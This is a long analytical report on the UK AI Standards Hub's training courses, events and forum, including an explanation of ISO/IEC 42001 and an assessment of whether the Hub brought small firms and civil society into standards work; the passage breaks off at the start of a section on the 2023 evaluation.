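# Training, e-learning and community programmes of the UK AI Standards Hub

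## What the AI Standards Hub is and whom it set out to help

The AI Standards Hub is a British initiative that helps people find, understand and use technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and take part in writing them. Three organisations founded it: the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body; and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's primary measurement standards. They launched it on 12 October 2022 as part of the government's National AI Strategy. The Hub's website has a database of standards, free online courses and a discussion forum. The Hub also runs webinars and workshops.

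Anyone may use the AI Standards Hub, but its partners particularly wanted to help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and consumer groups, and academic researchers. In its launch post, the Hub described these groups as under-represented in standards work and promised to help them take part. How much courses and events can help depends on how experts write standards and what they expect of newcomers.

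### How experts write a standard

A technical standard is a published document that sets out requirements, methods or definitions for a product, process or organisation. A committee of experts agrees its contents by consensus. Compliance is usually voluntary, although standards can underpin legislation, as the accident-prevention charity RoSPA points out.

In a set of slides on AI standards, BSI (2023) used "consensus" to mean general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, after a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. A determined minority can therefore make a committee deal with its objection, but only if it knows about the draft and turns up.

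Standards development organisations (SDOs) run the committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run SC 42, the international committee for AI. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, under the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC. Each country's experts take part through a national committee, which in the UK is BSI's ART/1. BSI says ART/1's task is to feed UK views into the work of both SC 42 and JTC 21.

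BSI's *ART/1*, the committee's online work list, divides the development of a standard into proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and publication. A proposal names a subject that needs a standard. If it proceeds, a working group of experts writes successive drafts, and national committees send back comments on them. Anyone can comment on the draft at the public comment stage. The committee then reviews the comments and decides what to change, the national committees vote, and the standards development organisation (SDO) publishes the text.

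ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, went through these stages while the AI Standards Hub was getting started. In the Hub's forum thread *What challenges do you face in participating in standards development?*, one contributor wrote that 50 countries were developing the standard and that readers had until 10 January 2023 to comment on the draft. The final version came out later that year.

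In mid-2026 the ART/1 list had 110 items in progress and 45 published standards, on subjects from the controllability of automated systems to the risks of generative AI. Anyone who wants to influence a standard has to work out which one matters and get involved at the right stage.

### Ways in, and what they cost

Commenting on a public draft is the easiest way to take part in developing standards. Commenters don't need a seat on a committee, but they must read a technical document and send remarks in the right form before the deadline. BSI (2020) asked the members of its drafting panels to promote public commenting to people interested in the subject. However, commenters are normally not present when the committee decides how to respond to their comments.

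A seat on ART/1 gives a person more say. Under BSI's *Committee Recruitment Policy* (2021), an applicant fills in an online form, attaches a CV, and has to show knowledge or experience that would help the committee. The committee's manager weighs the application against the existing mix of expertise and interests, and BSI tries to decide within four weeks. BSI's general policy for committee members also requires a suitable vacancy and, in many cases, the backing of a nominating organisation.

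Associations can supply that backing, or at least direct people to committees they could join. Six days before the Hub's launch, techUK (2022), the trade body for technology companies, put ART/1 on a list of committees it wanted more of its members to join. For consumers, BSI has a separate network of volunteers who represent the public interest, and RoSPA has advertised vacancies in it.

BSI requires less skill of its committee members than one might expect. Its *Committee Member Role Description* lists three essentials: relevant experience, an ability to influence people and build consensus, and ordinary computer skills. Some knowledge of what standards are for is desirable but not essential, and BSI trains new members after they join.

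Time is the greater burden. An active committee may meet three or four times a year, usually on weekdays between nine and five, and members have documents to read and discuss between meetings. They can attend online, which saves travel costs, but BSI does not pay them. A large company may count those hours as part of an employee's job, whereas the founder of a five-person firm has to take them from the firm's other work. Members who want to be more directly involved in a standard's text can put in additional hours as UK experts, who contribute their own knowledge to an international or European working group, or as UK delegates, who present the national committee's view at a particular meeting.

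In 2023, the UK committee, ART/1, had 118 experts. If the figures on BSI's chart follow the order of its labels, 24% came from academic and research institutions, 18% from large enterprises, 14% from SMEs and 4% from non-profits. This only partly matches the Hub's account of who is missing. Academics were the largest single group on the committee, so if they are under-represented, it must be elsewhere, perhaps in the international working groups. Non-profits were scarce, with about five people. The shares do not show who did the drafting, and a small firm with a seat may still lack the time to use it.

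### The partners, the money and the four pillars

*AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), a review that the government commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, describes what each founding partner brought to the Hub. The Turing Institute led the partnership, dealt with the government on the others' behalf and contributed its research on AI and society. BSI, which runs the British standards committees, brought its knowledge of how such committees work. NPL brought expertise in measurement, including ways to establish how much confidence an AI system's results deserve.

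The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) backed the launch, and its successor in this field, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), took over in early 2023. DSIT provided about £1.3 million in seed funding for the pilot, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The partners also contributed in kind.

The AI Standards Hub arranges its work under four pillars:

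- The observatory is a set of searchable libraries, chiefly the database of AI standards, which held nearly 300 entries at the launch.
- Community and collaboration covers workshops and other live events, along with the online forum.
- Knowledge and training consists of e-learning and taught sessions, both on the procedure of standards work and on the good practice that standards ought to capture.
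- Research and analysis produces studies of gaps in the standards landscape and recommendations for policy.

Training and community are the two pillars that bear most directly on who takes part, though a newcomer could hardly do without the database.

Funding was a concern from the start. The partners told Taylor and colleagues that a six-month horizon and an uncertain future had limited their ability to set long-term goals. The partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing, while DSIT wanted them to own the Hub fully and find a wider range of funders.

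It is unclear who funds the Hub in late 2026. After a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, techUK still described the Hub as government-funded, and in March 2026 DSIT held its own digital standards summit in Glasgow straight after the Hub's. In July 2026, the government broke up DSIT. According to the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, telecoms and online safety went to an enlarged DCMS, and science and innovation went to a renamed business department. The announcement mentions neither the Hub nor digital standards, and any of the three departments could plausibly have taken them over. The Hub's description of itself still names DSIT as its supporter.

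At the March 2026 summit, speakers from the Turing Institute, BSI, NPL and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) welcomed the audience as partners in the AI Standards Hub. UKAS assesses the organisations that test and certify products and companies. The Hub now profiles UKAS among the organisations behind it, but still calls itself a partnership of the original three, the Turing Institute, BSI and NPL, which were all still active that spring. Florian Ostmann, who had led the Turing Institute's work on the Hub, had by then moved to the London School of Economics.

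### What people told the partners before the launch

The earliest evidence about the Hub's audience comes from a consultation the partners held while designing the Hub. They ran six roundtables and surveyed more than 300 people to learn what users needed and which subjects the Hub should cover. The roundtables were one each for established companies that develop AI, large companies that buy it, AI start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with SDOs.

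The AI Standards Hub reported that people in these groups thought AI standards were highly relevant to their goals and were keen to use them and help develop them, but that most had very little experience of standards work. The partners asked each group to rate how important standards were and how developed its own thinking about them was. Every group rated importance higher, which the partners took as a clear demonstration of need.

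The respondents were, in the Hub's own words, "interested individuals" who had answered a call about AI standards, so they already cared about the subject. Their enthusiasm doesn't show that the small firms and charities that never saw the call, which the Hub most wanted to reach, felt the same. Respondents rated the importance of AI standards above the thought they had given them, but this also shows little, because most people would say the same of pension planning or cyber security. The Hub's summary has no scores or breakdown by group, so the size of the gap is unknown. Academic researchers, one of the groups the Hub set out to help, had no roundtable of their own, although the Hub counts academia among those who took part.

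The consultation is more useful on what gets in people's way, since interested people are the ones likely to have run into the obstacles. The Hub summarised their answers in the opening posts of two forum threads. In the thread on taking part, the AI Standards Hub reported an "overwhelming interest" in shaping standards, as opposed to merely hearing about them after publication, and four kinds of difficulty:

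- keeping track of the relevant projects
- understanding how the process works and how to get involved
- having the skills to help draft a standard
- choosing which standards deserve the effort, for instance by how widely organisations are likely to adopt them

The other thread, the AI Standards Hub's *What challenges do you face in using standards?*, is about published standards. The Hub listed difficulty identifying and tracking relevant standards, and a lack of resources within organisations.

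Most of these obstacles are problems of information or skill. A database can help with tracking, and a course can explain the process and teach people to write useful comments. But training cannot supply missing resources, such as a free working day for a committee meeting. If lack of time is what keeps small organisations away, even excellent training will bring few of them in. The Hub did not publish how many people named each obstacle, so the consultation does not show how much each one matters.

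Some evidence supports the partners' emphasis on knowledge. Taylor and colleagues report that one civil society interviewee told DSIT that standards organisations give newcomers no induction in the face of "very boring documents". BSI promises new committee members an information pack and introductory training, but they receive these only after BSI has accepted them. The Hub could fill this gap for people who are still deciding whether to apply.

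### From a course to a changed text

Taylor and colleagues record that the Hub's training is meant to bring more under-represented groups, especially SMEs and civil society, into SDOs, and to increase and coordinate British contributions. This aim rests on a chain of cause and effect. A person learns that AI standards exist and affect their work, then learns enough to follow a draft and see where to intervene. They join a committee or send in a comment, and the committee changes the text because of what they contributed.

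Each link needs different evidence. Website accounts and event attendance are evidence of awareness. Knowledge needs some kind of test, ideally before and after a course, although people's own reports are better than nothing. Applications to ART/1 and comments on drafts are evidence of participation, and what the committee did with those comments is evidence of influence. Good figures for one link are weak evidence of success at the next, because people drop out between stages. If, purely for illustration, one person in ten passed from each stage to the next, a thousand people who became aware of standards would yield a hundred who understood the process, ten who took part and one who altered a text.

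Even that would not necessarily be a failure, because about five people from non-profits sat on ART/1 in 2023, and five more would have doubled their number. The size of the Hub's audience is a poor guide to its success, since the Hub could change the committee noticeably by reaching a few dozen people or reach thousands without changing it.

A rise in membership also would not prove that people joined because of the Hub, since techUK was recruiting for the same committee in the month the Hub opened and interest in AI was growing quickly anyway. Influence is even harder to trace, because experts from other countries, of which there were 49 for ISO/IEC 42001, also have to agree to a British comment on an international draft.

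## What the online courses teach, and how ISO/IEC 42001 is covered

The AI Standards Hub's online courses should help people most with understanding AI standards. The Hub wants its training to equip people to contribute to new standards and to use and interpret published ones. The courses are free and short and start from the basics.

Taylor and colleagues counted seven e-learning modules at the end of the pilot. The Hub does not appear to have published a newer total. Catalogue entries list at least four courses as running on the Hub's own Moodle, a common software package for online teaching. One of the four is the first in a series of three, so the current number is probably six or more.

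The AI Standards Hub's catalogue includes other organisations' courses, according to a test version of its *Training* page, so counting the entries would not give the number of the Hub's own courses. The catalogue also seems to omit some courses by the Hub's partners. NPL's *AI and Machine Learning* page offers four free courses, and two of them, on explainability and on machine learning for measurement science, have no obvious counterpart in the catalogue.

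### The courses on the Hub's own platform

BSI wrote the AI Standards Hub's three-part series, *Introduction to standards*. Part 1 is self-paced, takes about an hour and explains what standards are for. Its catalogue description lists only benefits, such as more successful organisations and better public policy. That is reasonable for a first lesson, but someone deciding whether to spend several working days a year on a committee would also want to know the drawbacks.

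The AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to AI assurance*, also an hour long, is for anyone interested in AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The Turing Institute developed it with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), drawing largely on CDEI's guide to AI assurance. The course covers who is involved in assurance, what it might look like in practice, and how standards provide agreed criteria for judging a system. This would help a buyer question a supplier's claims.

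NPL wrote the one-hour course that the AI Standards Hub lists as *Introduction to trustworthy AI*. It covers different kinds of AI, people's concerns about them, and how outside organisations can help to make AI trustworthy. NPL's own page for the course distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a system that goes on to harm them, so the course is about how to show that a system deserves trust. Those who successfully complete it get a certificate from NPL.

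NPL also developed the course that the AI Standards Hub lists as *Risk Management Frameworks for Trustworthy AI*. The Hub says the course takes an hour, whereas NPL says about 15 minutes. According to NPL's *New course available*, it is for people whose organisations use AI in their in-house systems or are thinking of doing so, and it requires no prior knowledge of AI or risk management. It covers what risk means for an AI system, how organisations generally manage risk, which risks are specific to AI, and what risk management frameworks are for. NPL's listed learning outcomes include describing risk and summarising the purpose of the frameworks, but not carrying out a risk assessment.

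Two people commented under the entry for the trustworthy AI course that they could not open it. Hub staff could not reproduce the first fault. They traced the second to the Turing Institute's email accounts, which belonged to a separate part of the Moodle system, and suggested signing up with another address. The second fault would have affected people at the Turing Institute more than small firms or charities.

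The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* is a short text in numbered parts for those who would rather read. The opening part introduces standards development organisations (SDOs) and explains how BSI's committees mirror the international ones. It also argues for AI standards on the grounds that AI systems cross borders and make it hard to say who is accountable, and that standards bodies bring experts together internationally to work on such problems.

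The same text is available on the NHS Learning Hub, a training library for health and care staff. A collection there has included the AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) resource since September 2024. According to the stated outcomes, readers should be able to describe the types, functions and benefits of standards and identify some aspects of how experts develop them. The resource had no ratings when the library's page was captured, so the listing is evidence of wider distribution but gives little indication of readership.

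### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is much more demanding for learners than these introductions. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk processes and reviews an organisation uses to govern the AI it builds or uses. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard has the same clause structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. Someone who has worked with either will find much of it familiar.

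The main clauses describe a cycle. An organisation works out its circumstances, who has a stake in its use of AI, and what the management system will cover. Its leaders set a policy and assign responsibilities. It then plans how to deal with risks, provides the necessary people and resources, and carries out the plan. It checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, corrects what went wrong, and repeats the process.

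Planning involves two assessments that beginners could easily confuse. In an AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could stop it meeting its objectives for AI, and judges how likely and serious each problem would be. In an AI system impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The organisation has to do both because a system can work well for it and still harm other people.

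It then chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks. Annex A sets out the controls and Annex B explains how to put them into practice. Tim McGarr pointed out in *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001* that the draft used "shall" in Annex A and "should" in Annex B. In *Helping AI grow with standards*, BSI's Gavin Jones told Cooper that the standard gives guidance on policies, internal roles, ways for staff to report concerns, resources and impact assessments.

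An organisation selects the controls it needs to address its risks and compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. Not every control is compulsory, although a newcomer could conclude otherwise from the word "shall".

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without getting a certificate. If it wants one, an outside certification body audits it in two stages, normally checking first its documents and readiness and then whether the system works in practice. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page, UKAS accredits these bodies using ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all management system audits, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*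 reported in January 2026 that BSI was the first body to obtain this accreditation. LRQA has also obtained it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. It does not certify employees' competence or show that a particular AI product is accurate or fair. The AIQI Consortium, an international AI quality group, similarly contrasts the standard, which deals mainly with organisational practice, with the EU's AI Act, which deals with individual AI systems.

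### A small firm buys a recruitment tool

An engineering firm with 30 employees that buys an AI tool to rank job applications could limit its AI management system to recruitment, since the AIQI Consortium says an "organisation" under the standard may be a single department. The managing director would approve a short policy on what staff may use the tool for and make the head of personnel responsible for it.

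The firm's risk assessment might cover missing good candidates, facing a discrimination claim, or finding that the supplier has changed the model without warning. For the impact assessment, the firm has to consider how the tool could affect applicants. Someone with a career break or an unusual CV might lose the chance of a job and never learn why. The firm therefore has a person read every application the tool ranks low, asks the supplier for test results, and gives applicants a way to challenge a decision. It can leave out controls that matter only to companies building AI models if it records its reasons.

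Suppose that over six months the tool recommends 30 out of 100 applicants under forty, but only 15 out of 100 older applicants. The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in relevant experience. But the firm needs to investigate, and it might stop using the rankings in the meantime. It records what it found and did, and the managers discuss at their next review whether the safeguards are good enough.

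An auditor would want to see those records. The length of the audit depends on factors such as the size and complexity of the management system, and the AIQI Consortium warns that organisations also need substantial time to prepare. Firms without ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 may lack regular reviews and formal risk management, so they have more to set up. A firm of 30 might sensibly use the standard as a guide without getting certified, unless a customer asks for a certificate.

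The Hub's courses would be a starting point for the head of personnel. The risk course introduces the vocabulary, and the assurance course should help with working out what to ask the supplier. Neither course description mentions choosing controls, writing a statement of applicability or preparing for an audit.

### Where people can learn about the standard

The AI Standards Hub does not appear to host any course on ISO/IEC 42001. Its only known training on the standard was a workshop for certification bodies during the pilot.

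BSI and UKAS ran the workshop in December 2022, while the draft was open for public comment. Certification bodies usually wait until organisations have widely adopted a standard before building a service around it. McGarr, who worked for BSI, writes that the organisers brought certification bodies in early so that they could influence the text and start thinking about certification.

The participants had sent in comments beforehand and worked through them with one another and with committee members. Many wanted to know what particular terms meant. They also discussed how the draft fitted with other standards, including ISO/IEC 42006, which was then at an early stage. Some met again before the deadline. The organisers passed the resolved comments to ART/1, and each certification body could still send in its own comments.

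This workshop is the clearest case of Hub training leading directly to participation, since attendees contributed to a real draft standard. But McGarr does not report how many people attended, how many comments they made or whether these changed the standard. Certification bodies also had a commercial reason to attend and experience of working with standards, so their success does not show that a charity with neither would benefit as much from a similar workshop.

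Anyone else who wants to learn about the standard has to go elsewhere. AIQI Consortium's *ISO/IEC 42001 Course*, which UKAS hosts, is free and self-paced. Its six modules cover:

- the standard's purpose and benefits
- its structure and relationship to other standards
- the core requirements
- controls and how to implement them
- a plan for implementation
- differences between jurisdictions

The consortium recommends the first two modules to everyone, including senior managers, and the other four to the people who will do the work. The course includes examples, exercises and quizzes. It would be much more useful to the head of personnel at the engineering firm than anything the Hub hosts. UKAS is now one of the organisations behind the Hub, so the Hub could easily add a prominent link to the course.

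BSI sells its own four-hour course, *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Requirements On-demand eLearning*, for £395 plus VAT. It covers the standard's history, terms, structure and main requirements, and is for people who implement, maintain, supervise or audit an AI management system. The course has no tutor. Learners can combine it with other BSI courses to earn an auditor qualification, which may justify the price for a consultant. A small firm that only wants to understand the requirements would do better to try the free course first. Either way, the firm will probably need a copy of the standard, which BSI also sells.

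The Hub estimates that the four courses described above take four hours in total, as long as BSI's course on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Teaching the standard properly would therefore have been a large addition to the Hub's programme. BSI, which helps to run the Hub, also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells training and certification, including what BSI (2025) describes as an optional assessment of gaps and readiness before certification. There is no evidence that this interest explains the missing course. The partners may have lacked the money, and they have less reason to make a course now that UKAS hosts a free one.

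BSI has also taught the subject in webinars. *What is BS ISO/IEC 42001?* (2024) introduced the new standard to consultants, policy staff, researchers and senior managers, and included a question session. BSI advertised another webinar that combined findings from its research for the Hub with news of a certification pilot. Neither webinar was a Hub course that people could take later.

### From vocabulary to a comment on a draft

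The Hub's courses are strongest on vocabulary. Someone who takes all of them should know roughly what a standard is, what people mean by trustworthy AI and assurance, and how organisations think about risk. *Standards at a glance* also outlines the institutions involved. The courses are a useful introduction for someone who has never heard of a standards development organisation (SDO).

The material has less detail on how to participate in standards development. The fifth part, the AI Standards Hub's *Participating in standards development*, acknowledges that small firms and charities can find it hard to contribute and stay involved, and directs them to the standards database, the training page, events and the forum. It tells readers that by being on the platform they are "already on [their] way to becoming an active participant". This overstates their progress, since it gives no instructions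 for commenting on a draft or applying to a committee.

A short course could teach people how to comment on draft standards. A useful comment identifies the clause, explains the problem and proposes new wording. A learner could practise on a page from an old draft and compare the result with comments that a committee accepted or rejected. Preparation is worthwhile because the public has only two months to comment, as BSI's Jones told Cooper, and that is not long for someone who has never read a draft standard. The certification bodies got this kind of practice in December 2022, and the same format could work for consumer groups or small firms.

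Parts 2 and 3 of *Introduction to standards* may cover commenting, but the description of part 1 is not enough to confirm this. Live training may also fill some of the gap. Participants in the pilot still asked for more guidance on procedure, and Taylor and colleagues report that the partners suggested a certificate in AI standards skills and a fellowship for people taking part in standards development. Unlike an online course, a fellowship could pay for people's time.

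The courses offer only general preparation to people who want to use a published standard, such as those at the engineering firm. An exercise in working through ISO/IEC 42001 would help, though the AIQI Consortium's course already provides much of that help.

The catalogue does not give figures for how many people enrolled in the courses, how many finished or what they learned. Other platforms publish some of these figures. On Coursera, a commercial course website, the profile of BSI's training academy lists five courses and 381 learners, though that figure does not show how many finished. NPL awards certificates for *Introduction to Trustworthy AI*, so it should be able to count completions for at least that course.

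## Attendance at events and use of the online forum

The AI Standards Hub's course catalogue has no enrolment figures, but the Hub partners counted website accounts, newsletter subscribers and event audiences during the pilot. These figures are mostly evidence of awareness, and do not show whether the people who attended events took part in standards work.

### The pilot's audience

The launch event attracted 1,024 participants, 108 in person and 916 online. By April 2023, according to Taylor and colleagues, the Hub had 869 website accounts and 1,030 newsletter subscribers. The website had about 15,100 visitors during the pilot, or roughly 17 for every account. The private sector was the largest group of users, at 35.8%, but this figure does not separate small firms from large ones.

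People with an account can post on the forum and follow a standard to hear when its status changes. During the pilot, the Hub sent out news of ten such changes and recommended commenting on four standards open for consultation. Users clicked through 793 times to the BSI website that holds the drafts. These clicks are the pilot's closest measure of participation, since anyone who wants to comment has to open the draft first. But one person can click many times, and Taylor and colleagues do not report how many clicks led to a comment.

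The Turing Institute told the evaluators that the Hub had hosted 13 events with 801 live attendees in total, or about 62 per event. Recordings had over 500 views. The 13 events cannot include the launch, which alone had more than 801 participants. It is unclear whether someone who attended several events was counted more than once.

The evaluation's event counts are inconsistent. Its summary of the pilot's work lists three webinars, six workshops and three sessions of a forum for regulators, which makes 12 events instead of 13. Elsewhere, Taylor and colleagues credit the Hub's programme on trustworthy AI alone with four webinars, one more than the summary lists for the whole pilot. Loose labelling may explain some of this, since the six "workshops" include an online training session. Average attendance is small either way, because 801 people across 12 events would still be only about 67 per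 event. But the inconsistency makes it harder to work out how much of the programme was discussion of drafts and how much was teaching.

The AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators had a narrower audience. The partners designed it after two roundtables and surveys in which regulators said they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. It grew from 21 people to 71, representing 25 regulatory bodies. Taylor and colleagues also give 71 as the number of people reached across the three sessions, so that figure may be the total who came at least once. In that case, the growth shows that the forum attracted new people, but not that the first 21 came back.

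Regulators are a useful audience because a regulator that understands a standard can point companies to it. However, they are not among the under-represented groups the Hub particularly wanted to help.

### From an event to a draft standard

An event can influence a draft standard only if someone turns the discussion into comments and submits them to the right committee before its deadline. The organisers did this at the December 2022 workshop on ISO/IEC 42001. It is harder to tell what happened to contributions at other events.

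The pilot's events on transparent and explainable AI included a webinar, a training session on key concepts and a workshop to inform ISO/IEC standards. The webinar covered three standards. IEEE 7001 was already published, but ISO/IEC 12792 and ISO/IEC TS 6254 were still in development and open to new ideas. The AI Standards Hub promised that working group chairs and editors for all three would speak and answer questions, which would give newcomers unusually direct access to the people writing the drafts. Taylor and colleagues list the workshop but do not report how many people attended, what they proposed or whether their proposals reached ISO and IEC.

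They also single out BSI's efforts to get new people to comment through ART/1, the UK committee, as an innovative part of the events programme. The ISO/IEC 42001 workshop was probably one of those efforts. There is no count of the newcomers or their comments.

Some workshops were used for research instead. BSI interviewed people from industry and held workshops on the safety, security and resilience of AI. Jackson reports in *Exploring safe, secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI* that participants found "safety" the hardest of the three terms to define, because it could refer to how an organisation deploys a system or to what happens to people as a result. They thought security was better understood because cyber security standards already existed. These findings could help a committee decide what to write next, but Jackson does not name any draft they contributed to. The partners told Taylor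 and colleagues that they struggled to turn discussions into collaborations, and suggested more funding for community projects.

The best-documented later attempt was an online consultation session the Hub held on 6 November 2025 on ETSI EN 304 223, then a draft European standard on cyber security for AI from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The AI Standards Hub's *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2025) page set out a 90-minute programme in which DSIT would introduce the draft, speakers would go through its main sections, and participants would give feedback through questions and live polls. The polls were to cover definitions, gaps, and whether organisations could realistically implement the requirements.

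Places were limited, and the Hub asked people to register only if they could read the documents beforehand. That should have produced better feedback than an open webinar, but it also meant that small firms had to find time for both the reading and the session, which was on a weekday morning.

Issy Hall of DSIT, who spoke at the session, later wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that it "facilitated commenting on the draft EN" and that a range of industry participants took part. People therefore probably made comments, at least during the session. But neither Hall nor the Hub gives the number of comments, says who passed them to ETSI, or identifies any resulting change. Hall mentions no charity or consumer group among the participants, although the Hub had invited civil society.

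There was also little time left for major changes. ETSI was turning a technical specification it had already published, based on DSIT's code of practice on AI cyber security, into a European standard. National standards bodies, including BSI, took part in the consultation and vote. WiredGov reports that ETSI released the standard in December, the month after the Hub's session. Smaller corrections were still possible, and the Hub also wanted the feedback to inform later versions and guidance. On the evidence available, the session gave participants a real opportunity to comment on a draft, but nobody has shown that their comments changed the text.

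### Webinars and summits after the pilot

The AI Standards Hub continued to hold events after the pilot, though attendance figures are scarce. In early 2024, it opened discussion threads for two events with BridgeAI, a programme of the government agency Innovate UK that helps businesses adopt AI. One event covered what the EU's AI Act meant for British businesses, and the other covered using standards to put the UK's principles for AI regulation into practice.

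Two later sessions dealt with who takes part in standards work. The Hub held one on inclusive approaches to AI security standards around November 2024 and one on academic engagement around January 2025. The academic session's title included the phrase "research impact through standards development", which suggests that the Hub was trying to link committee work to research impact, which universities already reward. This is sensible for researchers who would otherwise do committee work as unpaid extra work. There are no attendance figures for either session.

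CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar* notice reports over 350 participants at the webinar on 4 February 2025 about standards for the EU's AI Act, more than five times the pilot's average. The Hub organised it with the inclusiveness task group of JTC 21, the European AI committee. The European Trade Union Confederation leads that group, which tries to bring more civil society input into the standards.

The speakers were well placed to show newcomers how to contribute. The AI Standards Hub (2025) listed the committee's chair, two experts working on its AI risk management standard, and Karen Yeung, a law professor who led the committee delegation of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. Someone from a charity could hear what the committee was writing and how an organisation outside industry had got involved. But companies also had a strong reason to attend, because the standards will help them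 comply with the Act. The figure of 350 is not broken down, so it is unclear how many people came from civil society or how many were British.

The Hub held its first global summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The programme included a panel on human rights in standards work and another on including regions that had historically taken little part in it (AI Standards Hub, 2025). The speakers came from organisations such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, the Brazilian software association and the campaign group ARTICLE 19.

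The second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, had more practical sessions. In one workshop, participants discussed obstacles to applying the ETSI security standard in critical national infrastructure such as energy networks. The AI Standards Hub planned another session as an "evidence-gathering and sense-making exercise" about AI assurance, with structured contributions from the audience. Both sessions could give committees useful information about how standards work in practice, but neither was a formal consultation on a draft.

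The Hub has not published attendance figures for either summit. In-person attendance was by invitation in both cities, as the AI Standards Hub (2025) announced before the London event, and anyone else could watch online. A live stream lets small firms and charities hear the talks without paying for travel. It is less useful for workshops and for meeting committee members, which may be how newcomers learn most about getting involved.

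Press coverage of the Glasgow summit concentrated on the speakers. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, quotes BSI's David Bell as saying that AI was testing the system "like nothing else ever has". Luis Aranda of the OECD argued that standards describe good performance but not how to measure it. White reports no audience contributions or resulting work on a standard.

By June 2026, the AI Standards Hub had also opened a thread for an event on two draft European standards, prEN 18228 and prEN 18286, which deal with risk and quality management under the EU's AI Act. The Hub's *Events* page listed no upcoming events that month. It is unclear what the Hub ran in the second half of the year.

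### How the forum was meant to work

People could take part through the online forum without attending events. The AI Standards Hub's *Forums* page had discussions about trustworthy AI, a general forum, and one about shaping the Hub. The Hub planned to add more forums if the community asked for them. It also attached discussion threads to individual standards, policies, courses and events, so someone reading about a standard could ask a question on the same page.

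At the start, the AI Standards Hub promised new forum topics every other Wednesday through October and November 2022. It invited people to introduce themselves and suggest subjects, and said their suggestions would direct the conversation. Its *Community rules* asked users to be civil, stay on topic and avoid advertising. Anyone could read the threads, but people had to log in to post.

The partners were also supposed to lead discussions. In the AI Standards Hub's *Safety, security and resilience* thread, BSI's team promised research, online discussion and events, with more details to follow there "over the coming weeks". This could have suited people with no time for meetings, who could have contributed whenever they liked and watched their ideas develop into research or a workshop.

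### How people used it

The welcome thread had no replies by early 2026. BSI's thread had one reply by August 2026, from someone recommending a study by the Office for Product Safety and Standards on AI and product safety. BSI carried out the interviews and workshops that Jackson describes but did not post the promised details in the thread, so anyone relying on the forum would have missed them.

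The AI Standards Hub's events forum was quiet too. In January 2026, it listed nine topics. Seven had one participant, one had two, and one, on putting the UK's regulatory principles into practice, had four. The forum counts the person who opens a thread as a participant, so seven topics had no response from anyone else. The thread for the ETSI consultation, for example, contained only the Hub's invitation to share thoughts. At most four people had joined threads that others had started.

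Threads about individual standards had even less discussion. Each of the eight in one AI Standards Hub listing had only one participant, as did those visible in the Hub's listings from August 2026. Most of the newest topics in June 2026 consisted of an identical sentence from the Hub inviting comments on a standard, so there was much less conversation than the number of threads suggests.

The two threads about the challenges people face should have interested almost everyone the AI Standards Hub wanted to help. The thread on taking part in standards development had four replies, from two people. One of them used the first reply to publicise the consultation on ISO/IEC 42001. The other, who worked in education and recruitment technology, was worried about a lack of control over algorithms. This concern was about AI itself and gave the Hub little information about how to make committees easier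 to join.

The AI Standards Hub thread on using published standards had one reply by July 2026. The contributor asked for a database of all the terms and definitions in the listed standards, with explanations of why they differed between standards and sectors. The Hub could act on this request, and the database would help newcomers in particular.

The forum worked somewhat better alongside a live event. Before the webinar on transparent AI, one person asked in its question thread how standards could keep up with fast-moving technology. A second person explained that BSI can publish the first version of a "Flex" standard in six or seven weeks, whereas a Publicly Available Specification, another of its fast-track documents, takes about a year. A third asked where to find standards for testing AI systems. More than a year later, nobody had answered that question in the thread, though the speakers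 may have answered it during the webinar.

People may have found the Hub useful without posting on its forum. They may have preferred live events, where they could ask an expert a question and get an immediate answer. Many account holders may have signed up only to follow particular standards. Empty threads also discourage people from posting, so a forum can stay empty even when its members have plenty to say.

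Some people read the forum without writing. In BSI's safety thread, the opening post and the single reply each had four votes, so there were a few more readers than writers. Most readers probably did not vote, and the Hub has not published page views for individual threads. Someone could have read the forum's notice about ISO/IEC 42001 and sent BSI a comment before the January 2023 deadline without posting or voting on the forum.

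## What the 2023 evaluation found, and whether participation changed

The fullest published evidence of what users thought of the AI Standards Hub comes from the government-commissioned evaluation of its pilot. Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "extremely successful" in their report, which is dated July 2023 and which DSIT published that October. Most of the users who answered DSIT's questions liked the Hub, but few answered, and neither the survey nor the interview questions covered whether they had joined a committee or commented on a draft.

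### Who asked the questions, and who answered

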